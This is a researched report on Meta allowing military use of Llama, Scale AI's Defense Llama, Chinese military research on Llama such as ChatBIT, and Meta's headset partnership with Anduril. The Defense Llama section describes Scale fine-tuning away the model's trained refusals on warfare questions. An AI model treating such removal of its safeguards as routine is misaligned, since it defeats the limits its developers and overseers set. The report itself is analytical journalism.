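# Meta's opening of Llama to US defense and its headset partnership with Anduril

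## What did Meta's licence forbid, and what did Meta allow in November 2024?

Llama is a family of large language models, AI systems that write text and computer code in response to a prompt. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released the first Llama in February 2023 and the last generation, Llama 4, in April 2025. Anyone can download the recent versions, but their licence forbids military use. In November 2024 Meta announced that American defense and intelligence agencies, and the companies working for them, could use Llama despite this ban. In May 2025 Meta partnered with the defense company Anduril to build headsets for soldiers.

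In November 2024, Meta permitted US defense use of Llama. It did not have to deliver anything to the Pentagon, because the model files were already free to download.

### What a download gives the user

Training a language model produces a large set of numbers, the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. OpenAI keeps GPT-4's weights private, so its customers must send their prompts to a server they don't control. Meta publishes Llama's weights. In *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, the Washington think tank CSIS counts Llama among the models that users can inspect, modify and operate themselves.

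An army can therefore run Llama on a closed network, and its questions stay on that network. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on a smaller, specialised set of documents. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024), a paper by US Army researchers from the month before Meta's announcement, gives both reasons for their interest in such models. Fine-tuning can help a model handle the acronyms and jargon in Army writing, and a model that the Army hosts itself is less likely to leak classified material to a commercial supplier. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says that the company cannot see what licensees type into a downloaded model, or what comes out, unless they send it to Meta or publish it.

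Meta calls Llama "open source". Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, reported that many open-source developers disagree, mainly because Meta does not disclose its training data and limits what people may do with the models. The Open Source Initiative, which coined the term and maintains its definition, objects particularly to the limits on use. An open-source licence may not contain a field-of-use restriction, a term that rules out certain purposes whoever the user is. The organisation argues in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* that developers should be able to decide how to use a technology without asking another party. Its follow-up on the Llama 3 models, *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, found the same defect and some new ones. Meta is more careful in its FAQ than in its press releases. It answers the question "Are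 Llama models open source?" by saying that they come under "a bespoke commercial license". "Open weight" is the more accurate label, partly because of the ban on military use.

### The clause

Meta's ban on military use is in the *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, a list of forbidden uses that binds anyone who accepts the licence. Users agree not to use the model, "or allow others to use" it, for "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". The same item covers materials and activities subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on exporting weapons and military technology, so the ban covers a good deal of ordinary engineering work at a defense contractor as well as anything on a battlefield. A separate item bans use for "guns and illegal weapons", including weapon development.

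The ban's scope is open to some argument, because the policy lists military use as an example of activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm". A contractor who wanted Llama to summarise repair manuals could argue that this poses no such risk. The likelier reading is that Meta treated anything military as dangerous by definition, and the press read it that way in 2024. Meta has not clarified this. Its FAQ explains what "critical infrastructure" means in the policy, using Burlington's electricity grid as an example, but has no entry explaining "military".

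Five months after opening Llama to the American military, Meta repeated the military clause in its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025). It extended the clause to activities subject to two US laws against biological and chemical weapons, and added a separate ban on removing a model's safety measures. The Llama 3 policy was still on Meta's website in August 2026 with its military clause intact.

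### The announcement

Meta announced the change on 4 November 2024 in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, a post by Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then its president of global affairs. Clegg wrote that Meta was making Llama available to US government agencies, "including those that are working on defense and national security applications", and to private companies supporting them. He argued that American models should become the world's open standard, ahead of Chinese ones. Three days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers tied to China's army had built a military chatbot on Llama, but the post was probably not a reply to that story. Meyer pointed out that nobody assembles so many corporate partners in a couple of days. Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security* noted that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's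 chief executive, had told investors the week before Clegg's post that the company was working to get Llama adopted "across the US government".

Clegg named fourteen partners. Six sell cloud computing, data or software services (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, Databricks and Snowflake), and three are consultancies (Accenture Federal Services, Booz Allen and Deloitte). The other five (Lockheed Martin, Leidos, Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI) do substantial business with the military.

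Most of the work Clegg described was mundane. Oracle was building a tool on Llama to process aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. Lockheed Martin had put Llama into its "AI Factory" for writing code, analysing data and improving business processes. Amazon and Microsoft were hosting the models on their secure clouds for sensitive government data, and IBM was bringing them to national security agencies that run their own data centres. The exception was Scale AI, a Meta-backed company that prepares data for training AI systems, which was fine-tuning Llama for national security teams, for work "such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". Clegg did not name any military unit or intelligence agency that was using these tools.

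In the post, Meta spoke warmly of America's "closest allies" but offered them nothing specific. A Meta spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg, in a story carried by NDTV, that similar agencies and contractors in the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would also get Llama. The list covered the United States' four partners in the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing partnership, but did not include Israel.

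### An exception for chosen users

Clegg's post did not mention the acceptable use policy, but a Bloomberg story and a newspaper report carried by Deccan Herald both described the move as an exception to it. That description is accurate because Meta left the public ban in place. Meta owns the rights to Llama, so it can let one party do what its standard licence forbids for everyone else.

Under the FAQ, a "government agency, government partner, or other entity" with a use that the licence prohibits can send Meta a detailed request, which Meta will consider case by case. The licence bans certain uses, but the exception depends on who the user is. Scale AI has Meta's approval to build a tool on Llama 3 for planning military operations, while a company in a country outside the list would breach its licence by building the same tool without Meta's agreement.

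Meta would have no say in how the listed US agencies or their partners used Llama, according to the Bloomberg story. Its spokesperson said that countries were responsible for using AI ethically and in line with international law. Clegg set no conditions in his post beyond that general appeal. He did not rule out any military task or ask agencies to report back. He also did not specify which items of the policy Meta was lifting, so an outsider cannot tell from the post whether the permission also covers the separate ban on weapon development. Agreements with individual partners may settle these questions.

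### Defense Llama

Scale AI's product, released the same day as Clegg's post, is the best-described military use of Llama by an American company. According to Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024), the company fine-tuned Llama 3 on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and policies meant to match the Pentagon's rules for armed conflict and its ethical principles for AI. Users could reach the model only through Scale's Donovan platform, inside controlled government environments. Its stated purposes included planning military or intelligence operations and working out how an adversary might attack a US base.

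Dan Tadross, Scale's head of federal delivery and a Marine Corps reservist, explained how Scale built the model in DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils 'Defense Llama' large language model for national security users* (2024). Commercial models are trained to decline questions about warfare, which is sensible for the general public but useless to a staff officer. He said an officer who asks for help in an exercise and is told to seek a diplomatic solution will slam the laptop closed. So Scale trained the model on examples of the answers it wanted, then adjusted its tone using human feedback and the intelligence agencies' style guides. In the demonstration, a second commercial model refused questions that Defense Llama answered at length.

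This was possible because Scale had the weights. A company with the right data could train out much of the caution Meta had trained into Llama 3, and the Llama 3 policy did not prohibit this. Under the Llama 4 policy, the same work would seem to need Meta's permission both for the military purpose and for removing the safeguards.

DefenseScoop reported that Scale had configured and tuned the model "over the last year", starting well before Meta announced any exception. Scale's launch post described a collaboration with Meta and quoted Meta's chief strategy officer, David Wehner, praising it. Meta had probably agreed privately before November, though neither company gave a date.

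Three weeks after the launch, The Intercept (2024) showed munitions and targeting specialists a sample exchange from Scale's website, in which a user asked the model for advice on choosing a weapon for an air strike. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said that the answer "completely fails" and that anyone proposing such a tool to a real targeting team would be laughed out of the room. Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb disposal technician, found factual errors. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who directs the consultancy Armament Research Services, called the output "generic to the point of uselessness to almost any user". He thought it even more dangerous for a non-specialist, who would be less likely to spot the mistakes. The experts also faulted the model for accepting the question at all, since a competent human would have asked for the missing facts first.

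Scale replied that it was "ridiculous" to treat a hypothetical example on a website as the output of the deployed model, and added a caption reading "for demo purposes only". Meta declined to comment. Scale's defense is partly fair, because the experts graded an advertisement. But Scale chose the example and promised accurate and relevant answers in the same sales material. DefenseScoop's reporter watched the live tool handle a similar question and described a long reply listing several factors to consider. The reporter quoted no outside expert on the reply's quality, so the quality of the real product remains an open question.

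The extent of Defense Llama's use is also unclear. Tadross said that some users in combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world, already had access "on certain networks", but he would not say which networks or units. Scale did not answer when The Intercept asked whether customers used the tool as advertised. The company has since widened its pitch, and Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense* offers "custom LLMs for defense" built on Llama 3. Meta took a 49% stake in Scale in 2025, according to OODA Loop. Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon awarded Scale a $500 million contract for sifting data and assisting decisions, five times the size of a September 2025 deal. The award is good evidence that the Pentagon likes Scale but weak evidence about Llama, since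 the contract's description does not mention Defense Llama.

### More allies and a federal stamp

In September 2025, Meta extended the exception to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. Joel Kaplan (2025), Meta's chief global affairs officer, named nineteen partners in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*. Deloitte and Leidos were no longer on the list, and the newcomers included Google Cloud, the chipmaker AMD and two smaller firms, Ask Sage and EdgeRunner AI. Kaplan wrote that Meta would consider further countries "in consultation with the US government", which gave the government an acknowledged part in deciding which militaries Meta would allow to use Llama.

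The Llama 4 policy withholds rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from any company with its principal place of business in the EU. A French or German contractor would therefore seem to need a second permission before building on those models. Kaplan does not address this in his post.

In the same month the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's purchasing agency, added Llama to OneGov, its programme for buying software once on behalf of every agency. Meta's *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* (2025) says the arrangement needed no procurement negotiations because the models were free. The GSA (2025) called its own contribution "backend work", chiefly verifying that Llama met federal requirements. That saves each agency's lawyers and security staff some effort, which may matter more than it sounds. But neither announcement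 mentions the acceptable use policy, and most civilian agencies had never needed an exception to it.

### Use on the record

Civilian use is the easiest to document. Fortune (2025) reported that the GSA's staff chatbot, GSAi, ran on several models, including Llama 3.2 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and that one employee rated it "about as good as an intern". Staff of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency used Llama 2 to sort federal workers' replies to an email offering deferred resignation, according to a WIRED investigation excerpted in beSpacific's *DOGE Used a Meta AI Model to Review Emails From Federal Workers*.

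The strongest military case is CamoGPT, the Army's in-house chatbot. Aidan Doyle, a data engineer on the project, told the Army's acquisition magazine that his team does not train models but hosts published ones from "companies like Meta, Google and Mistral". The Meta model is almost certainly Llama. Comanse (2025), in *ARMY INTELLIGENCE*, put the number of users at 75,000, on both unclassified and secret networks. The work appears to be clerical. A U.S. Marine Corps message, *COMMUNICATING THE AVAILABILITY OF AUTHORIZED NIPR AND SIPR LLM CAPABILITIES* (2024), lists writing up awards, summarising reports and drafting weekly situation updates as suggested uses.

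The Marine Corps issued that message on 21 October 2024, two weeks before Clegg's post, and the Army had first deployed CamoGPT that spring. If CamoGPT used Meta's models from the start, soldiers were using Llama while the only published rule forbade it. The message does not name the models, so this is only a suspicion. Still, an army can run a model it has already downloaded without waiting for an announcement.

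A second Army system very probably includes Llama too. In the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025), the models available on a platform supplied by Ask Sage include "LLM3A.3.3", which looks like a garbled Llama 3.3. (The Army had the platform write the article.)

Kaplan's own example of military use is weaker, because it may not have involved Llama. He cited a pilot with the Army's Combined Arms Support Command on speeding up repairs. The pilot is real, and Givens (2026), in *Modernizing Army Maintenance Training*, describes personnel at Fort Lee in Virginia filming maintenance tasks through Meta's Aria smart glasses from April 2025. In a later experiment at a base in Washington state, remote experts guided soldiers by voice alone or with video, and the testers compared both with having an expert in the room. But Givens never mentions Llama, and the only language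 model he names is Google's Gemini, which Meta planned to use for benchmarking.

The evidence for the Oracle, Lockheed Martin, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM projects is still Meta's announcement. The projects may well be in daily use, but no agency has described using them the way Doyle described CamoGPT.

The Pentagon's newer purchases have gone to other companies. GenAI.mil, the department-wide portal that opened in December 2025, started with Gemini and later added Grok and ChatGPT, according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out* (2026) reports that the Army is keeping CamoGPT alongside it. In August 2026 the CamoGPT centre and EdgeRunner AI announced an open-weight model made for the Army, but the excerpt of the announcement in Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate* does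 not identify the base model. Meta was not among the seven companies that signed agreements with the Pentagon to put AI on its classified networks, according to the list in Tom's Hardware. Microsoft and Amazon were, and both host Llama for government customers, so Llama could still be running on those networks under another company's contract.

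## What did Chinese military researchers do with Llama?

The military chatbot that Reuters reported on 1 November 2024 is ChatBIT, an intelligence tool. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, published a longer study of ChatBIT and several related projects the same day. He told Reuters that this was the first substantial evidence of experts from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, "systematically researching" open models for military purposes (the story also ran in Dawn as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, 2024). Cheung was right about the research, but it is much less clear whether the PLA got anything useful out of Llama.

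### ChatBIT

Much military intelligence comes from public material such as news reports and social media posts. Analysts call this open-source intelligence, a term unrelated to open-source software. Language models could help process this material, but they sometimes invent facts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, considered existing models too unreliable for the job. They collected about 100,000 military dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune a 13-billion-parameter Llama model.

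Three of the six authors work at the Beijing Institute of Technology, which presumably explains the chatbot's name. One is at Minzu University of China. The other two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, work at separate institutes of the Academy of Military Science (AMS), the PLA's leading research body. The paper lists only one grant, from Beijing's natural science fund. ChatBIT looks more like a university project with army co-authors, although Cheung attributes it simply to AMS researchers.

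The team built ChatBIT to answer questions and hold conversations on military subjects. According to Dawn, they hoped to move on to "strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making". They reported no results for any of those.

### Why it was cheap

Citing the ChatBIT paper, Cheung (2024) writes in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* that Chinese military researchers have relied heavily on a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A language model consists largely of matrices, which are big grids of numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of them. With LoRA, the developer leaves each original matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the model computes with W + BA.

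*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) lists a width of 5,120 for Meta's 13-billion-parameter model, so a typical matrix has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million numbers. If B is 5,120 by 8 and A is 8 by 5,120, together they have about 82,000 numbers, a third of one percent as many. (The developer chooses the 8, and small values are common.) Training therefore needs far less memory, and the model keeps most of what it had already learned.

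Meta had already paid for the expensive part, which was training the models. Touvron and colleagues needed about three weeks on 2,048 high-end chips to train the largest model in the family, whereas the 13-billion-parameter version runs on one chip. Reuters could not establish how much computing power the ChatBIT team had, but an ordinary university laboratory could carry out a project of this kind.

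Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the team had achieved much. She told Reuters that 100,000 dialogues were "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train most models. Her doubt is reasonable, because a set of that size can teach a model military vocabulary, some facts and the expected style of answer, but is unlikely to make a small model reason much better. Her comparison is slightly unfair, though, since fine-tuning sets are always tiny beside the original training data, and ChatBIT kept whatever Llama had learned from its own trillion tokens.

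### What the scores can show

Zhang and colleagues tested ChatBIT against Vicuna-13B, an academic chatbot that also began as a 13-billion-parameter Llama. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on a measure called BLEU, and 3.2, 2.3 and 1.6 points higher on three versions of another, ROUGE. They concluded that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information on military questions.

ChatBIT's higher BLEU and ROUGE scores are decent evidence that its answers resembled the reference answers more closely than Vicuna's did, but they are poor evidence about hallucination, the problem the team set out to solve. Both measures count overlapping words. BLEU counts how many short word sequences in the model's answer also occur in a reference answer prepared beforehand. ROUGE compares single words, pairs of words, or the longest sequence of words that appear in both texts in the same order. If the reference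 answer is "The missile has a range of 300 kilometres", a model that wrongly answers "The missile has a range of 3,000 kilometres" will score very well, while one that correctly answers "It can hit targets 300 km away" will score badly.

ChatBIT's lead may also come from training on more Chinese text. Touvron and colleagues removed non-English pages from the web crawl that supplied two thirds of Llama's training data, and the twenty languages in their Wikipedia data did not include Chinese. If the test was in Chinese, as seems likely, the extra training alone could have added several points. Vicuna was also a weak comparison, because it dated from March 2023, more than a year before the ChatBIT paper, and nobody had tuned it for military subjects.

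The team also offered two examples comparing ChatBIT with Vicuna. According to Cheung, ChatBIT described the US Army Research Laboratory fully and accurately, while Vicuna got it wrong. ChatBIT also explained a metric for evaluating weapons systems in more depth. Cheung reports that the AMS experts took such results as a sign that the model was ready for deployment, but two examples that the developers picked themselves cannot support that conclusion.

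Some headlines wrongly credited ChatBIT with 90 percent of GPT-4's ability. The figure comes from a claim by Vicuna's developers that their model reached about 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality, as graded by GPT-4. ChatBIT scored higher than Vicuna in word overlap on military questions, but that does not show how either model compares with GPT-4.

### Which Llama, and which licence

Zhang and colleagues almost certainly used the first-generation Llama. They called their base model "LLaMA-13B", with no "2" and with the capitals that Meta used for that generation. The Reuters story, as Dawn and The Japan Times printed it, identified the model as Llama 2 13B, as did Acen (2025) in *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI*. Cheung also wrote "Llama 2", but described a model with a training corpus of one trillion tokens and cited Meta's paper of February 2023. Touvron and colleagues list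 the same figure for the first 13-billion-parameter Llama, and Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, after the paper Cheung cited.

Meta licensed that model for research only, as the survey *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024) notes, and introduced its acceptable use policy later, with Llama 2. Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, was therefore probably citing the wrong document when she told Reuters that any PLA use was "unauthorised and contrary to our acceptable use policy". But a research licence would not have covered a working intelligence tool either. Meta sent the first weights only to researchers who applied for them, but somebody leaked them online within about a week, so the team may never have agreed to any licence.

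A Meta spokesperson added that the alleged role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI. ChatBIT's base model was indeed outdated, since it was sixteen months old when the ChatBIT paper appeared in June 2024 and Meta had moved on to Llama 3. But it was not the only version in use, because other Chinese defense researchers were using Llama 2.

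### The arms companies and the patents

Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to help train software that chooses electronic-warfare tactics in simulated air combat. Cheung reports that reward scores, the points a simulation awards for moves its designers consider good, rose by roughly 25 to 31 percent. The software therefore improved in the researchers' simulation, but nobody has shown that the gain would carry over to real air combat.

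Researchers at an institute of NORINCO, a state-owned arms manufacturer, explored using Llama 2 to direct the computer-controlled forces in training simulations so that they would react more realistically to events. Cheung describes the design and its hoped-for benefits but gives no test results.

Patent applications also mention Llama. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, describes one from October 2024 in which the PLA's National University of Defense Technology proposed processing satellite imagery with two small Meta models, Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B. In December 2024, Geng, the ChatBIT co-author, and AMS colleagues filed another for turning English-language websites into Chinese news briefs. It listed Llama among several possible base models, a month after Meta had publicly called such use unauthorised.

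### Did anyone deploy it?

No public evidence shows that ChatBIT is in service. According to Dawn, the researchers did not say whether anyone had put it to use, and neither they nor China's defense ministry answered Reuters. Cheung used the word "Deployed" in a heading about policing and electronic warfare, but the work he describes there consists of studies and a simulation.

A contractor called DataExa lists PLA theatre commands among its clients and sells a "military large model" named Tianji. In October 2023 the company said the platform behind Tianji combined several models, including Llama and ChatGLM, a Chinese open-weight family. But Haver found video from the following month indicating that Tianji's intelligence chatbot ran on ChatGLM. Llama may therefore have contributed to the product without being part of the chatbot that analysts use.

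The most likely place to find Llama in use in the PLA is a hospital, in a model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Independent reported that the general hospital of the Central Theatre Command had authorised the use of DeepSeek's "R1-70B" to suggest treatment plans to doctors. DeepSeek's full R1 model is far larger. The 70-billion-parameter version is Meta's Llama 3.3, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on answers from R1. Unless the hospital got the name wrong, it chose a model built on Llama, perhaps without knowing it.

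In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia chips for research with "DeepSeek-70B", probably the same model, and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, found the request among thousands of AI-related PLA procurement documents.

### How much did Llama add?

Chinese military researchers probably didn't do much with Llama, because the PLA had Chinese substitutes from early on and has since turned to them openly. DataExa's chatbot was already running on ChatGLM in 2023. In October 2024, before the Reuters story, a NORINCO institute applied for a patent on an intelligence model built on ChatGLM. The same month, a military buyer asked for GLM, from the same Chinese developer, on an office network, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which describes a report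 by two US House committees. A Chinese model was also a more natural starting point than the first Llama for work in Chinese.

DeepSeek's releases in December 2024 and January 2025 sped this up. By late May 2025, Haver had counted over 150 references to DeepSeek in procurement documents from the PLA and China's defense industry, including repeats from the same document, and significantly fewer to Qwen or ChatGLM. A later Reuters review, published in Taipei Times (2025), found a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen. More recent notices in the House report also mention Kimi and MiniMax. The PLA also has a political reason to prefer these models. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) describes how Chinese sources present DeepSeek as a triumph of "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning less reliance on Western technology.

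Most of this is evidence of demand, since tenders record what a buyer wants. The House committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. NORINCO unveiled a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle in February 2025, but Reuters could not establish whether all the products in its review had been built. Cheung and Lau call the PLA's adoption "nascent", and some PLA experts have doubts. Specialists at an army academy considered R1 too big for small drones, while the more compact V3 sometimes produced unstable or overly aggressive tactical suggestions. If the PLA is still unsure how to use much better models, a 13-billion-parameter Llama from early 2023 is unlikely to have changed its capabilities.

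Llama probably helped Chinese defense researchers mainly by giving them a free model on which to learn fine-tuning, a skill they could then apply to DeepSeek or Qwen. DeepSeek also used Llama as the base for its 70-billion-parameter model, but it made a 32-billion-parameter version from Qwen in the same way, so Llama was convenient but not essential. More substitutes have since become available. Luong (2026) found in *Two Loops* that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, and that developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Qwen has also overtaken Llama in total downloads, according to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*.

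Chinese military researchers have also used American models whose weights they cannot download. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found researchers using the outputs of leading OpenAI and Anthropic models to train Chinese systems for defense work (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*).

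## What are Meta and Anduril building for the US Army?

Anduril is developing glasses and helmets for American soldiers, with displays from Meta. A soldier wearing them should be able to see teammates, suspected enemies and drone video without looking down at a screen. The Army is still testing prototypes. Anduril's work with language models, including Llama, is so far a side project that it funds itself.

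### Luckey, Microsoft and the failed headset

Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, made his name with Oculus VR, which built virtual-reality headsets for gaming. He sold it to Facebook (now Meta) for $2 billion in 2014. Facebook fired him in 2017 after a controversy over his support for Donald Trump, and he started Anduril with three partners the same year. As Bort reported in *Meta and Anduril work on mixed reality devices for the US military* (2025), the first draft of their pitch to investors already included a military headset called EagleEye. The investors, who knew Luckey from Oculus, thought he cared too much about proving Facebook wrong, and he now agrees. They persuaded him to build the software first.

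Anduril's Lattice software takes in data from sensors, drones and other military equipment, uses machine learning to detect and classify objects, and combines everything into one picture that can also be viewed through a headset.

In November 2018 the Army signed an agreement with Microsoft, worth up to $22 billion over ten years, for a headset called the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* (2025). Microsoft adapted its commercial HoloLens and added low-light and thermal sensors, a radio and a body-worn computer. A wireless link to the rifle showed the weapon sight's view on the display.

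The Army bought 10,000 units of the headset's first two versions, and users reported headaches, eyestrain and nausea. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the Army had never defined what level of soldier approval would count as success. He warned that the Army might waste up to $21.88 billion on a device soldiers did not want to use. Microsoft then redesigned the display. The Army's budget request for the new version works out at about $81,000 per headset.

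Bort writes that the Army took the program away from Microsoft in February 2025. But according to *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, from the Pentagon's weapons-testing office (DOT&E), Microsoft asked to transfer the contract to Anduril, and the Army agreed in April. That same month, the Army cancelled its assessment of the redesigned headset and stopped all testing and production. It does not intend to field any version of IVAS.

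Anduril acquired mostly a software job, so the widely cited $22 billion figure is a poor guide to what it took on. According to Defense Daily's *Anduril Unveils EagleEye AI-Powered Headsets, Building Variant For Army’s SBMC Program*, the old program now covers software and integration under the name Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)-Architecture. The Army opened a separate competition, called SBMC, for the new headsets.

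### What the companies announced

Meta and Anduril announced their partnership on 29 May 2025. ASDNews' *Anduril and Meta Team Up to Transform XR for the American Military* says they will "design, build, and field" a range of extended-reality products to sharpen soldiers' perception and let them control autonomous machines on the battlefield. The products would connect to Lattice and build on the work of Reality Labs, Meta's headset division. Luckey said his mission had long been "to turn warfighters into technomancers".

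The companies stressed that they had used private capital, "without taxpayer support", but they had already submitted a joint proposal for SBMC, and in September the Army awarded Anduril $159 million for prototypes. They also said that commercial parts would save the military billions of dollars. They gave no calculation, but some saving is plausible because Meta has already paid for a decade of research on consumer headsets.

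### The Army's glasses and EagleEye

SBMC is an Army program, while EagleEye is a family of products that Anduril develops at its own expense, which Luckey puts at "hundreds of millions" of dollars. Anduril based its SBMC headset on EagleEye. In October 2025 Luckey told reporters that three other EagleEye variants fell outside the Army program's requirements. One is a helmet that encloses the whole face to protect it from blasts, and Anduril was developing the other two with a customer outside the Army that he did not name.

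Anduril's plans for EagleEye go beyond the Army glasses. Its launch text, in Frag Out Magazine's *Anduril’s EagleEye Puts Mission Command and AI Directly into the Warfighter’s Helmet*, describes a three-dimensional map for rehearsing missions, sensors that monitor the area behind the wearer, and alerts when the helmet detects radio signals. The wearer could also direct drones and "call for fires", meaning request artillery or air strikes. Anduril's Australian subsidiary also showed EagleEye at a Canberra exhibition in November 2025, as Majumdar reported in *Anduril promotes new AI-based combat helmet for Australia*.

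Meta supplies the displays and waveguides, which are thin transparent plates in front of the eyes. A tiny projector sends light into each plate near the edge, and the light bounces along inside until a fine structure in the plate directs it out towards the pupil. The soldier sees the image laid over the real scene.

Anduril supplies the cameras for night and poor visibility, the controls, and its Lattice software, and it integrates all the parts. Oakley's military brand provides the eyewear, Qualcomm works on the display engine and processor, and Gentex handles ballistic protection.

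While the new hardware was under development, Anduril tested its software on leftover IVAS headsets. *Anduril Awarded Contract to Redefine the Future of Mixed Reality*, the company's account in Soldier Systems Daily, describes a test in which a headset wearer could direct drones more than three kilometres away over a radio link, without a dedicated pilot. The test shows that the link worked, but not how well a soldier could manage the drones under fire, which is the harder problem.

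### The competition

Anduril is one of three companies building SBMC prototypes. Rivet, a startup whose executives include former HoloLens staff, won $195 million. Its contract covers 470 devices, according to UploadVR's *The US Army Will Test Hundreds Of Anduril & Rivet AR Headsets*, and its design is a thick pair of glasses with a cable running around the soldier's existing helmet. Elbit Systems of America, the US arm of an Israeli defense company, joined in March 2026 with a $120.5 million contract, which Hartley announced in *ELBIT AMERICA AWARDED U.S. ARMY CONTRACT TO ESTABLISH A NEW CLASS* (2026).

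The Army wants a day-and-night system for soldiers on foot, in companies and smaller units. DefenseScoop's *Army awards more than $350M in contracts for Soldier Borne Mission Command* (2025) reports that officials called it a "fight first" system, with training as an added benefit. Officials also asked bidders how they would prevent nausea. Luckey answered that he is "the world's best head-mounted display designer" and that nobody gets sick in EagleEye, except with roller coasters and spinning helicopter simulators.

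Losing the headset contest would embarrass Anduril but probably not ruin it. Anduril built SBMC-Architecture, the platform for integrating the new headsets, on Lattice, so a rival's glasses would presumably run Anduril's software. Luckey has said that the "real prize" is to have everyone in the Army using headsets tied to the Army's wider command network. Anduril is doing well with that network, which also relies on Lattice. Lawrence reported in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026) that the Army was extending it to more units. In March 2026 the Army had also merged some 120 to 130 existing Anduril orders into one agreement with a ceiling of $20 billion, though Mathews noted in *A turning point at the Pentagon* (2026) that it has no obligation to spend that much.

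### Where language models come in

Bort wrote in May 2025 that the devices would use Llama, but the companies' announcement did not promise this. It mentioned Llama only as part of Meta's related national security work, for which Meta had named Anduril as a partner in 2024. A year after the announcement, James O'Donnell reported in MIT Technology Review that Llama was one of three models being tested, along with Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has clashed with the Pentagon over limits on military use.

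The models are meant to turn a soldier's speech into commands that software can carry out. In O'Donnell's example, the process starts with a drone searching for a target and ends with the system recommending a strike, which the chain of command must approve.

Developers commonly build such a feature by giving the model a list of the actions the software offers, each with blanks to fill in. For "send a drone", the blanks might be which drone, where to, and what to look for. If a soldier says "have a look behind that ridge", the model picks the action and fills in the blanks, and ordinary software carries it out. Older voice systems needed set phrases, which people forget under stress. A language model can handle loose wording, but it can also fill in a blank wrongly, and a command to search the wrong ridge is as valid in the software as a command to search the right one.

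Recommending a strike is far more serious than sending a drone to look at a ridge, where a mistake wastes a few minutes. Before a strike, somebody has to establish what the drone has found, who else is nearby and whether an attack would be lawful. A model that is excellent at interpreting speech may be bad at all of this. The Army should therefore test the two abilities separately and not treat a good score on voice commands as evidence that the recommendations are sound.

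Voice control also seems to go beyond the Army's original order. In August 2026, Quay Barnett, who runs Anduril's soldier systems business, listed it among the features the company was developing with its own research money. He told reporters that "frontier models being body worn" could add much more than the Army had first planned for, according to DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program*.

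Llama has an advantage if the model has to run on the computer a soldier wears, because Anduril can load a small version that works even when the enemy is jamming the radio. Claude and Gemini would need a working connection or a special arrangement with the supplier. They are probably much better at difficult reasoning than a Llama model small enough for that computer, but interpreting short commands may not require difficult reasoning.

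Rivet wants to go further. Its chief executive, Dave Marra, imagines a soldier commanding an AI agent that commands the robots and drones, as Terrill reported in *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (2026). The soldier would approve a plan without choosing each step.

### What soldiers have tested

Members of the 75th Ranger Regiment tried Anduril's first SBMC headsets in field-like conditions at the company's Seattle test site around the start of August 2026. Each set had glasses, a bar of night-vision and thermal sensors, a small computer, a battery and a controller. Barnett said Anduril had "already delivered" these phase-one systems, in the low hundreds. The company later corrected him, saying that it still owned them and that they were not formal deliveries under the contract.

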